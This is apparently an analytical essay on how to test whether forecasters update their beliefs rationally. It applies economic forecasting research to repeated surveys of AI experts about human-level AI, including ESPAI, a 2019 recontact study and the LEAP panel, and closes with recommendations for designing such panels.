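All three tests can give misleading results when we apply them to a group's average. Suppose everyone knows that next year's inflation is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, so everyone forecasts 2%. Each forecaster then sees a private indicator that is equally likely to read 2 points too high or 2 points too low.

If inflation will be 4%, half the forecasters see a reading of 6% and half see 2%. A 6% reading is possible only if inflation will be 4%, so the forecasters who see it move to 4%. A 2% reading is possible whether inflation will be 4% or 0%, so the forecasters who see it stay at 2%. The average forecast rises from 2% to 3%, which is one point too low. If inflation will be 0%, the average falls from 2% to 1%, which is one point too high. In both cases the average underreacts, and the remaining error equals the revision, so regressing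 the error on the revision gives a coefficient of 1.

Yet nobody has made a mistake. The people who revised are exactly right, and the others are off by 2 points in a direction they couldn't have known. If we run the same regression on individuals, the coefficient is zero.

The general result takes three lines. Suppose each person sees the true value x plus some private noise, and closes a fraction G of the gap between her old forecast and what she sees. The noisier the information, the smaller G should be. In the average of a large group the noise cancels out, so the average forecast closes a fraction G of its gap to the truth:

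F₂ − F₁ = G × (x − F₁).

The error that remains is

x − F₂ = (1 − G) × (x − F₁).

Dividing the second line by the first gives

x − F₂ = ((1 − G)/G) × (F₂ − F₁).

The revision to the average forecast therefore predicts the average's error with a coefficient of (1 − G)/G. This is 1 when G is 0.5, as in the example, and 0.25 when G is 0.8. Changes in x after people make their forecasts add errors nobody can predict but don't alter the coefficient.

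Each forecaster is right to be cautious, since her own reading may be wrong. But the average forecast contains far more information than any one person has, and it still responds to news as weakly as one person's forecast would. In an individual's revision, the response to real news tends to be too small and the response to noise is entirely unwarranted, but with the right G these two errors offset each other.

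Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a coefficient of about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast. Under this model, forecasters close about 45% of the gap each quarter, since (1 − 0.45)/0.45 is roughly 1.2. The same pattern could arise if people saw identical news but checked it only occasionally. But Bordalo and colleagues report that only 2% of the panel leave their forecast of real output growth unchanged in a typical quarter. In about 75% of quarters, fewer than 80% of those forecasters revise in the same direction. This suggests that they pay attention but see or notice different things.

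The other two tests go wrong in the same way. Suppose the forecasters in the example get a new reading every quarter. If inflation will be 4%, half of those still in doubt learn this each time, so the average forecast goes from 2% to 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so Nordhaus's test would show a strong positive correlation between successive revisions. The group's mean probability of 4% inflation goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and so on, for a total movement of about 0.083, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The average therefore moves only a third as much as one rational person's forecast should, even though each forecaster makes a single jump of 50 points, a movement of exactly 0.25.

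A survey's mean probability can therefore move in the same direction round after round even when no individual is slow to update. This has a different cause from the drift of medians. Nobody can predict the mean's direction before any readings arrive, but an outsider who has seen it rise once can predict that it will rise again.

If the forecasters saw the average, they could use this too. In the example, an average of 3% is possible only if inflation will be 4%, so they would all change their forecasts to 4%. Real forecasters do see past averages, and when Bordalo and colleagues allow for this in their model, the results are very similar. The economy they model keeps changing, so last quarter's average doesn't reveal everything about this quarter. The arrival of HLMI is closer to the example, since there is one fact to learn. If researchers trusted each other's judgement and read the survey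 results, private information alone shouldn't cause the mean to drift for long.

### Averages that underreact and individuals who overreact

Only individual forecasts can reveal whether people are as rational as those in the example. Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression of errors on revisions both ways, for averages and for individuals. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey of about 40 financial institutions, which together gave them 22 series of forecasts up to 2016. Three of the series were:

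| Forecast | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Growth of industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |

When the average forecast of GDP growth rose by one percentage point, growth tended to come in 0.56 points above the new average, so the average had reacted too little. When a single forecaster raised her forecast by one point, growth tended to come in 0.22 points below her new forecast, so she had overreacted. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, however, individual forecasters also underreacted.

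The coefficient for the average was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine. The coefficient for individuals was negative in 14, and significantly so in eight.

We can reproduce this contrast by making the forecasters in the inflation example react 50% too strongly. Those who see 6% move to 5% instead of 4%, and those who see 2% still don't move. If inflation turns out to be 4%, the average forecast has risen by 1.5 points, to 3.5%, and is half a point too low, so its coefficient is +1/3. The forecasters who revised went up by 3 points and ended one point too high, so the coefficient for individuals is −1/3. If they had reacted twice as strongly as they should, half the forecasts would be 6% and half 2%, and the average would be 4%, matching actual inflation.

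A consensus can thus look sluggish, or even perfect, when its members are all overreacting. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that the real forecasters also overreact by about 50%. They attribute this to people giving too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still unlikely.

The coefficient for individuals might be negative for reasons other than overreaction, such as typing errors. If someone types 3.5% when she means 3%, her revision is half a point too high and her error half a point too low, which looks like overreaction. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues compared forecast errors for one quarter with forecast revisions for a different quarter. The relationship was still strongly negative. This test accounts for isolated slips, but not for a passing mood that affects all of someone's answers on the same day.

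The pattern appears in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps forecasters anonymous, as well as in Blue Chip, which publishes their names. This suggests that forecasters aren't just exaggerating to stand out.

The result is clearer for some forecasters and kinds of forecast than for others. For most variables, between 20% and 30% of forecasters had significantly negative individual coefficients, and about 5% had significantly positive ones. The individual records of the rest did not distinguish them from rational forecasters.

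Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, followed individual professionals and did not reject rationality. They thought earlier studies had rejected it partly because those studies used averages. Other studies had compared forecasts with economic statistics that agencies later revised, and forecasters couldn't have known the revisions. Keane and Runkle also allowed for forecasters' tendency to make similar errors at the same time. Their finding is compatible with Bordalo and colleagues' later one, because neither price series in the later data has an individual-level coefficient that is significant at the 5% level.

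Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, object that the coefficients for individual inflation forecasters are unstable over time. They compared this instability with the predictions of eight models, five behavioural and three based on rational expectations, and none fitted. If they are right, a single coefficient estimated over several decades may combine years when a forecaster overreacted with years when she underreacted.

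The strength of the news may matter as well. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An AI researcher might therefore overreact to each month's minor results and underreact to ChatGPT. A single measure of whether she overreacts would miss this difference.

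### Evidence from probabilities and stated uncertainty

The forecasts in these economic studies are mostly single numbers, but Augenblick and Rabin tested probabilities. Between 2011 and 2014, over 3,000 people gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events and could update them at any time. On average, the probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. People whose probabilities moved unusually a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit.

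Random variation in people's answers also produces excess movement. But it could account for the whole 20% only if someone who really believed 50% reported numbers spread over a range nearly as wide as 25% to 75%. By contrast, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. Unlike a survey average, a market price lets participants learn from each other as they go.

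More recent work looks at how uncertain forecasters say they are. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (2024, journal version 2025), Clements, Rich and Tracy tested whether forecasters' stated variance for a fixed event shrinks as the event approaches. They found strong evidence that it does, as Bayesian learning predicts. They also show that Nordhaus's kind of test, which an earlier study had applied to these variances, isn't suitable for them. A rational forecaster expects to become less uncertain, so revisions to her uncertainty have a predictable direction.

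This shows that forecasters' confidence changes in the right direction, but not whether their forecasts move by the right amount. Augenblick and Rabin also show that the expected squared change in a rational forecaster's forecast must equal the expected fall in her variance. Suppose she expects 2% inflation with a standard deviation of 1 point, which will fall to 0.8 next quarter. Her variance will fall from 1 to 0.64, so her forecast should typically move by the square root of 0.36, or 0.6 points. If she never reports her uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a 0.6-point move is too large.

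*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2006) therefore recommends asking for probabilities and deriving the central forecast from them. ESPAI already does something like this by collecting three points on each respondent's probability curve.

### Members who come and go

Bordalo and colleagues report that members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters contribute for a median of about 16 quarters and a mean of 23. If stays average 23 quarters, a panel of 40 replaces one or two people each quarter.

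Replacing panel members at random hardly affects the average forecast from one quarter to the next. Individual forecasts of consumer price inflation have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so replacing two members at random would typically move the average by about 0.03 points. Revisions to the average are typically about 0.5 points.

Turnover is harder to dismiss when forecasters don't leave a panel at random. Engelberg and colleagues found that people whose forecasts are more favourable than their own stated probabilities imply tend to give such forecasts again in later surveys. If five people in a panel of 40 always forecast one point more growth than the rest, and typical forecasters replace them, the average will drop by 0.125 points and stay lower. Over ten years most of the members will have changed, so turnover alone could cause a slow trend in the average. In their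 2011 paper, Engelberg and colleagues warned against relying on such trends for this reason.

Bordalo and colleagues largely avoid the composition effect by calculating each person's revision before averaging, so the average includes only forecasters who stayed in the survey. They also drop anyone with fewer than ten forecasts, so their results describe people who stay with the survey for years and may not be typical.

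An economist who wanted to use ESPAI's 2023 round in the same way would have to discard most of the responses, because most of the respondents were new.

### Lessons for a single event decades away

The regression of errors on revisions can't yet be used on forecasts of HLMI by 2050, because the outcome may not be known until then. The other two tests need only the forecasts. A forecast's final error is the sum of all later revisions, so any systematic mistake must eventually appear in the revisions. A panel could find it before 2050, though it might not appear in the first few rounds.

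The greater difficulty is that economists have many outcomes to test forecasts against, while AI forecasters have only one. Bakhshi and colleagues studied about 70 fund managers who forecast British inflation for seven Decembers, once a month for up to two years beforehand. The managers' average forecast was persistently too high for six of the seven. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that such a bias in any one year is not evidence against rationality, because a single shock just before the outcome can leave every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction, so only the pattern across years counts. When they tested the revisions, they found no significant evidence of inefficiency.

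Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling events when there are so few, to make the test more powerful. This wouldn't help much with HLMI, because the same news moves the probabilities for 2040, 2050 and 2060.

Even a long economic record can contain less evidence than it seems to. Between 1992 and 2016, the average forecast of the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was about half a percentage point too high. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to the long decline in interest rates, to which forecasters adjusted only partly. The roughly 100 quarterly surveys all took place during that one decline. If AI researchers keep expecting progress to be slower than it is, their errors could likewise reflect one mistaken assumption.

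Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. One yes-or-no event, followed to its end, contributes at most 0.25 on average, so a researcher would need at least 12 events. A panel of 300 people who each revised by 10 percentage points would reach a total of 3 in one round, since 300 × 0.1² = 3. But the test assumes independent forecasts, and these people would all be reacting to the same year's news.

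Comparing members of a panel with each other doesn't solve this either. Suppose half of them think language models will lead to HLMI. They raise their probability by 5 points after an impressive year and lower it by 5 after a disappointing one. The other half think language models are irrelevant and never change their probability. After two impressive years, the same people have raised their probability both times, so Nordhaus's regression gives a slope of 1. If a disappointing year had followed an impressive one, the slope would be −1. When the two kinds of year are equally likely, the slope averages zero, but a panel with only three rounds would give either 1 or −1.

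Inconsistent answers are also a bigger problem for AI forecasts. Random variation with a standard deviation of s adds about 2s² to the excess movement in each revision. If s is 10 percentage points, this adds 0.02, twice the movement from a genuine 10-point revision. Professional forecasters answer the same questions every quarter and soon see how they did. Most AI researchers have little practice and no quick feedback, and ESPAI's $50 payment doesn't depend on accuracy. Repeated surveys might improve their answers but might also change how the panel thinks about AI.

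The distinction between private and public news does carry over. Bordalo and colleagues show that the average underreacts less when more of the information is public, while the coefficient for individuals stays the same. In the inflation example, if everybody saw the same indicator, the average would behave like one person's forecast and its coefficient would be zero. Private information could therefore help explain why the HLMI forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, when researchers in different areas saw different parts of the field's progress. It is a weaker explanation for a gradual response to ChatGPT, which nearly all of them could try. They could still have disagreed about what it meant, and only their individual forecasts would show whether the same people kept revising in the same direction.

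## Studies that asked AI forecasters more than once

Few researchers have collected repeated AI forecasts from the same people. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did so in autumn 2019 and believed they were the first. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that they wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey and received 84 replies. They could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts with their forecasts from about three years earlier. They also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and obtained 289 usable forecasts.

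### Samples that agreed and individuals who moved

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date, separate samples | 2058 | 2060 |
| 50% date, 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 |
| Chance by 2050, separate samples | 38% | 34% |
| Chance by 2050, 49 matched respondents | 31% | 18% |

Opinion hardly changed between the separate samples, but the combined forecast of the 49 people who answered twice moved later by 14 years. Both results could be right if new authors were more confident than returning ones, because this composition effect would have cancelled out the returning researchers' growing scepticism.

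However, the two groups in 2019 answered different questions. The matched respondents saw the same definition of HLMI as in 2016, which covers every task. The new sample was asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier to achieve and doesn't mention cost, so people should expect it sooner. If the new sample had seen the old definition, its date would probably have been later than 2060. The field as a whole may therefore have become more sceptical too, with the easier definition hiding the change.

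The 49 were already somewhat more sceptical than the full sample in 2016, perhaps partly because researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner and were less likely to answer the second survey. Only 14% of those who answered it had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Between 2016 and 2019, the gap in the estimated chance of HLMI by 2050 grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Since nobody in the new sample saw the old definition, we can't tell how much of this growth came from the change in definition and how much from surveying different people.

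The table lists 2058 for the 2016 survey, while AI Impacts reports 2061 from the same survey, because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. Like AI Impacts, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. But they then took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters, and drew one curve from those two medians.

A curve made this way can differ from what any respondent believes. A gamma distribution's average wait is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 60, 10 and 20, so their average waits are 60, 20 and 80 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20, so the average wait for the combined curve is 40 years, although the median respondent expects to wait 60. The combined curve isn't an average of the respondents' probabilities, so it can drift even if everyone updates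 rationally.

### A delay that depended on the wording

The raw answers are more informative than the combined curve. All 49 people answered in the same framing both times, so a switch of framing can't explain any change. For the 22 people in the fixed-years framing, the average probabilities of HLMI were:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 9% | 5% |
| Within 20 years | 21% | 11% |
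| Within 40 years | 42% | 25% |

These figures understate how far the group moved. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. HLMI is at least as likely by 2059 as by 2056, so the group's average probability for 2056 must have fallen by at least 17 points. Anchoring on the horizons doesn't explain this, since people who anchored would have given much the same answers in both surveys.

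The other 27 people, who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, showed no such change. Their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, so the date moved from 2063 to 2059. Their dates for a 10% and a 90% chance each became later by six years.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the two framings separately, the p-value for the change was 0.026 with fixed years and 0.86 with fixed probabilities. If nothing had really changed, at least one of two such tests would still give a p-value of 0.026 or lower about 5% of the time. The evidence for the 14-year delay therefore comes mostly from 22 people, and the evidence that even they changed their minds is borderline.

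### What a sample of 49 could have detected

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for all 49 forecasters together, a change in the combined curve as large as the one they observed would arise by chance in about 10% or 11% of cases, depending on the measure. They attribute the lack of significance to the small sample, but they also describe researchers' forecasts as stable. The small sample is the better explanation, because a test that can't rule out zero change may not be able to rule out a large change either.

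We can estimate how large a change such a sample could detect. Suppose people's individual revisions, expressed as the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average revision of 49 people then has a standard error of 25/√49, or about 3.6 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true average revision would need to be about 2.8 times that, or 10 points.

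The actual average change may have been smaller. If the 22 people in the fixed-years framing lowered their probability by 17 points and the other 27 didn't change theirs on average, the average for all 49 would have fallen by about 8 points. A sample of this size would miss a change like that fairly often, but would probably detect one as large as the rise of 12 to 17 points between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds. If AI Impacts had matched even 50 people across those two rounds, we would know roughly how much individuals changed their minds after ChatGPT.

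The matched sample is too small to be useful for narrower milestones. Zhang and colleagues showed people the same milestones as in 2016, but no milestone had more than ten matched respondents. Two people forecast when AI would sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this moved from 2038 to 2405 by the median method, but stayed at 2033 when Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

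Taken together, the returning respondents' milestone answers in the fixed-probabilities framing moved later (p = 0.04), but the wording of these questions had also changed. In 2016 the organisers asked when a milestone would be feasible, and in 2019 they asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public, which should generally happen later. The new sample saw the same stricter wording, yet gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. For both milestones and HLMI, the returning respondents' dates appear to have shifted later relative to the change between the samples.

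### Repeat respondents in ESPAI's 2022 round

In 2022, AI Impacts had a second chance to compare individuals' answers over time, because about 45 of its 738 respondents had also answered in 2016. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the 2022 survey included a matched analysis, but they don't give its results.

With 45 people, such an analysis would have roughly the same power as the 2019 study. The analysis would be more valuable if some of the 45 were also among Zhang and colleagues' 49, because those people would have given three forecasts and made two revisions. If taking part in 2019 had no bearing on taking part in 2022, we would expect an overlap of 49 × 45/352, or about six people. The true number is probably higher, because people who answer one survey tend to answer others, but it is unlikely to be large enough for a convincing test.

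### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, launched a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys the same people about once a month and should run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the American public.

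ESPAI surveys authors at AI conferences, while LEAP's organisers looked for people whom policymakers might consult: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Of about 4,000 people on their main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was lowest in industry, at 3.5%. LEAP's monthly commitment attracts a smaller share of people than ESPAI's single questionnaire, which 15% answered in 2023. To correct for this, the organisers reweight the answers to match the people they set out to reach, and Murphy and colleagues say this doesn't change their main conclusions.

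LEAP's organisers pay participants partly based on the accuracy of their forecasts. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The payment and the time spent should mean fewer careless answers that could be mistaken for revisions.

The organisers had planned to start repeating questions in the second year, but they started after about nine months, in Wave 8 of April and May 2026. The repeated question asks how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, and the organisers use this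 to calculate her expected level.

### What changed in nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose by 0.07. The same people in the matched groups answered both waves, so differences in who responded can't explain the changes in those groups' averages.

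Among the 264 participants, the expected level stayed within one level of its earlier value for 74%, rose by more than that for 15% (about 40 people), and fell by more for 11% (about 29). If the institute had published only each wave's median, readers would have seen at most a modest rise and wouldn't have known that about two in five of the larger changes were downward.

The 74% may still have changed their forecasts substantially, because one level is a big step on this scale. An expert could move from 7.5, between credit cards and electricity, to 8.4, between electricity and agriculture, and still be counted in the 74%. The share of matched experts whose most likely outcome was a technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%, which means many of the smaller revisions must have changed which outcome experts thought most likely.

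The rises in the averages are probably too large to be due to chance in who answered. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in that wave. If the 264 people had the same mix, about 218 were experts and 46 were superforecasters. Individual revisions would need a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels for large moves to be as common as they were. The standard errors would then be about 0.06 for the experts and 0.13 for the superforecasters, so each group's average rose by about three standard errors.

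Some of the superforecasters' rise may reflect what they learned from the experts. LEAP publishes its results, and panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, as we would expect if superforecasters had seen the experts' answers and moved towards them. Such a move would be reasonable, but it would be an effect of belonging to the panel and would not show how superforecasters respond to news about AI.

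Repeating the survey doesn't seem to raise people's answers by itself, since the public's answers barely changed. But the comparison is imperfect because members of the public spent less time on the survey and may have followed AI less closely between waves.

### Real revisions and inconsistent answers

A bigger problem is that many of the large individual moves may not have been changes of mind. A rational person's expected level on a fixed scale should follow the martingale rule and move only as much as her uncertainty falls. By that standard, LEAP's panelists moved a lot. Since 26% of them moved by more than one level, the average squared revision was at least 0.26.

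The experts' average forecast in Wave 8 gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a variance of roughly 1.3. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of such variation across LEAP's early questions came from uncertainty within individual forecasts, and the rest from disagreement between people. If the same holds here, a typical panelist had a variance of about 0.65. Squared revisions of 0.26 would then be justified only if her variance in Wave 1 was about 0.9, which would mean that more than a quarter of her uncertainty about 2040 disappeared in nine months. If news arrived at an even pace until 2040, only about 5% would disappear in that time.

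This rough calculation from published averages suggests that some of the movement was noise. It can be hard to decide whether AI will be more like electricity or agriculture, so someone might answer differently on another day without having learned anything. If each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, about a quarter of people would move by more than one level even if nobody had changed their mind. The institute could do this calculation properly because it has each person's full set of probabilities from both waves.

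Two answers from each person aren't enough to tell whether their revisions are predictable. Suppose a panelist's expected level rises from 7.0 to 8.2. If her third answer is 9.1, she may be absorbing the news too slowly. If it is 7.1, the second answer was probably a slip or a passing mood. If it is 8.2 again, she may have responded fully the first time.

With a third wave, researchers could run Nordhaus's test across the whole panel, but they would have to allow for noise. If people's answers change only because of noise, each revision will on average undo half of the one before. Suppose someone's true view never changes, but she answers one level too high in the second wave. Her answer will rise by one level and then fall by one level. If she instead answers one level too low in the first wave, her answer will rise by one level and then stay the same. Averaged over both kinds of error,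 a rise of one level is followed by a fall of half a level.

The average rise of 0.20 or 0.39 doesn't settle the question either, because all 264 people were responding to the same nine months of news.

### Forecasting what other panelists will say

In LEAP's first survey, the organisers also asked how fast AI would progress by 2030, and described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI would match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

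Instead of that probability, the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Building on criticism by Yarrow Bouchard, another forum member, the pseudonymous forum writer titotal pointed out that three questions had become mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and how many panelists will choose it.

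The answers can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. Her forecast of the percentage should be

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

This is close to one of titotal's own examples. The best answer depends on how the organisers score it. They penalise squared errors, so her best answer is the average, 35%. If they penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

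Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and titotal reports that one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably combines answers from people who understood the question differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and changed three passages in the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project. Copies with the original wording are still online.

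The researchers also defended asking the question this way. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can count how many panelists say it was and use that count to score and reward the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that it is useful to learn what someone expects other experts to conclude, even if nothing would change that person's own mind. He also noted that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings, so an error in one question has little effect on them. Titotal agreed that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but recommended asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is, and adding a separate question that the organisers can score.

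For a study of updating, titotal's proposal is clearly better. In the example above, if the woman raises her probability of rapid progress by 10 points, from 23% to 33%, her forecast of the panel's answers should rise by only 6.5 points, because she doesn't expect all the panelists to judge correctly. Asking her to forecast the panel's answers would therefore make her look slower to update than she is. Her answer could also change without any news about AI, if she lost confidence in the other panelists. And if she misread the question the first time and answered 23%, then read it correctly the second time and answered 35%, researchers would wrongly record a 12-point revision.

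The choice of scenarios may have influenced answers too. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's post, argued that even the "slow" scenario is optimistic, because it includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expect less progress have no better option, and may take the slow scenario as a hint about what counts as normal.

LEAP used a similar approach in Wave 8 for its first question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Because the 2050 date applies only if the panelists do agree before 2100, someone with exactly these views would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the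 late 2050s.

### Later waves and early outcomes

LEAP has kept surveying its panel since Wave 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ended in July 2026. Neither compares individuals' answers with their earlier ones, so the question about AI's impact by 2040 remains the main published evidence on how LEAP's members revise their forecasts.

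Some of the panel's short-term forecasts have already been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks smaller when measured in problems rather than years, because the test had only 15 problems and 33% means five. One reader noted that the four best earlier models had together solved three different problems.

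In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos, so most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

As with the milestones in ESPAI's 2022 round, these misses don't show that anyone was slow to revise. With a panel, though, researchers can check whether the people who missed by the most later raised their other forecasts, and by how much. In 2022 the institute also ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes became known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate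 overall, which helps readers decide whose forecasts to trust but doesn't show how well either group updates.

Waves 9 and 10 may eventually provide better evidence on updating, because the organisers asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. For example, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Each panelist thus said in advance roughly how the pace of progress should change her forecast. A panelist who gave these two figures and concludes by the end of 2030 that progress was rapid should then be near 10%, unless she has also learned something else that bears on the risk. If she is still at 2% and can't name any such reason, she has failed to update as her earlier answers implied she should.

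## How a panel of AI experts should be designed

The 2019 recontact study matched HLMI forecasts from only 49 people, and LEAP has so far published repeat answers to only one question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying a consistent panel may help separate genuine updating from noise. How well this works will depend on whom the organisers recruit, what they ask and how often.

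### How much precision matching adds

Suppose n people answer a question in each of two rounds, and their answers have a variance of σ² both times. If the rounds are separate random samples, the variance of the estimated change in the average is

2σ²/n.

If the same n people answer both times, it is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between their first and second answers. Someone who is unusually confident in the first round tends to be unusually confident in the second, and this part of her answer cancels when we subtract one from the other. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023), in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, give a general formula for samples that partly overlap. For two samples of equal size in which a share γ of the people answer both times, it becomes 2σ²(1 − γρ)/n.

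If the same person's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, each person who answers both rounds adds as much precision to the estimated change as about 3.3 (1/0.3) people per round in separate samples. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and 300 people answer each round, the estimated change has a standard error of 2.4 points with separate samples, 1.8 if two thirds of the people answer both rounds, and 1.3 if everyone does. Organisers using separate samples would need 1,000 people per round to reach 1.3 points.

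The advantage shrinks if people answer inconsistently. With a correlation of 0.3, a matched respondent is worth only 1.4 unmatched ones. Organisers can keep the correlation up by giving each person the same wording every time.

ESPAI is already large enough to measure average changes well. If its 461 HLMI answers from 2022 and 1,714 from 2023 were random samples of one population, the standard error of the change would be about 1.6 points. Surveying the same 220 or so people both times would give a similar standard error and also show how each person's answer changed.

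### More waves and more topics

Neither formula accounts for news that moves everyone's forecasts together. Suppose a typical year's news moves everybody's probability up or down by 10 points. For 300 matched people, the variance of the average revision is 10² + 1.8, which gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Surveying 3,000 people would only reduce it to 10.0. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) finds the same problem in a simple panel model, where the effective sample size with n people and T periods is T, not n × T.

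Organisers should therefore fund more waves before they recruit more people. AI Impacts describes sending $50 each to about 2,000 respondents, or $100,000 for one round. The same money would pay 250 people for eight waves.

Since a single event has only a limited amount of uncertainty to resolve, the panel also needs questions on different subjects. If the news on any two of K questions has a correlation of r, the questions are worth about

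K/(1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only three. Twenty questions about language model benchmarks might be worth even less, because one new model could change the answers to all of them. A better set would also cover household robots, drug discovery, chip prices and court rulings on copyright.

### What to ask in each wave

The organisers should ask about the same event by the same calendar date in every wave, such as HLMI by the end of 2050. To test updating, they need each panelist's probabilities for several dates. They should also ask for the year by which each panelist sees a 50% chance. Asking for both would expose some of the inconsistency that ESPAI found between its two framings. If a panelist gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2050 but names 2045 as her 50% year, the organisers can ask her to reconcile the two before they record her forecast.

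The panel needs at least three waves, because Nordhaus's test compares one revision with the next. A fourth would help with careless answers, which make successive revisions partly cancel and so can hide a tendency to update slowly. The change from the first wave to the second and the change from the third to the fourth have no answer in common, so one careless answer can't affect both. Organisers could also ask a random subset of panelists a few of the same questions again after two weeks. Little will usually have happened in that time, so most of the difference between the answers will be noise.

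Some questions should have answers within a year, so that researchers can compare panelists' revisions with their errors. Short-term questions chosen to track a broader view of the future also give panelists evidence that bears on their long-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an AI Digest survey that was meant to help track one such view, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. But the survey collected only one forecast per person, so it could measure errors but not revisions. A panel should ask about each December's outcome twice, say in January and July.

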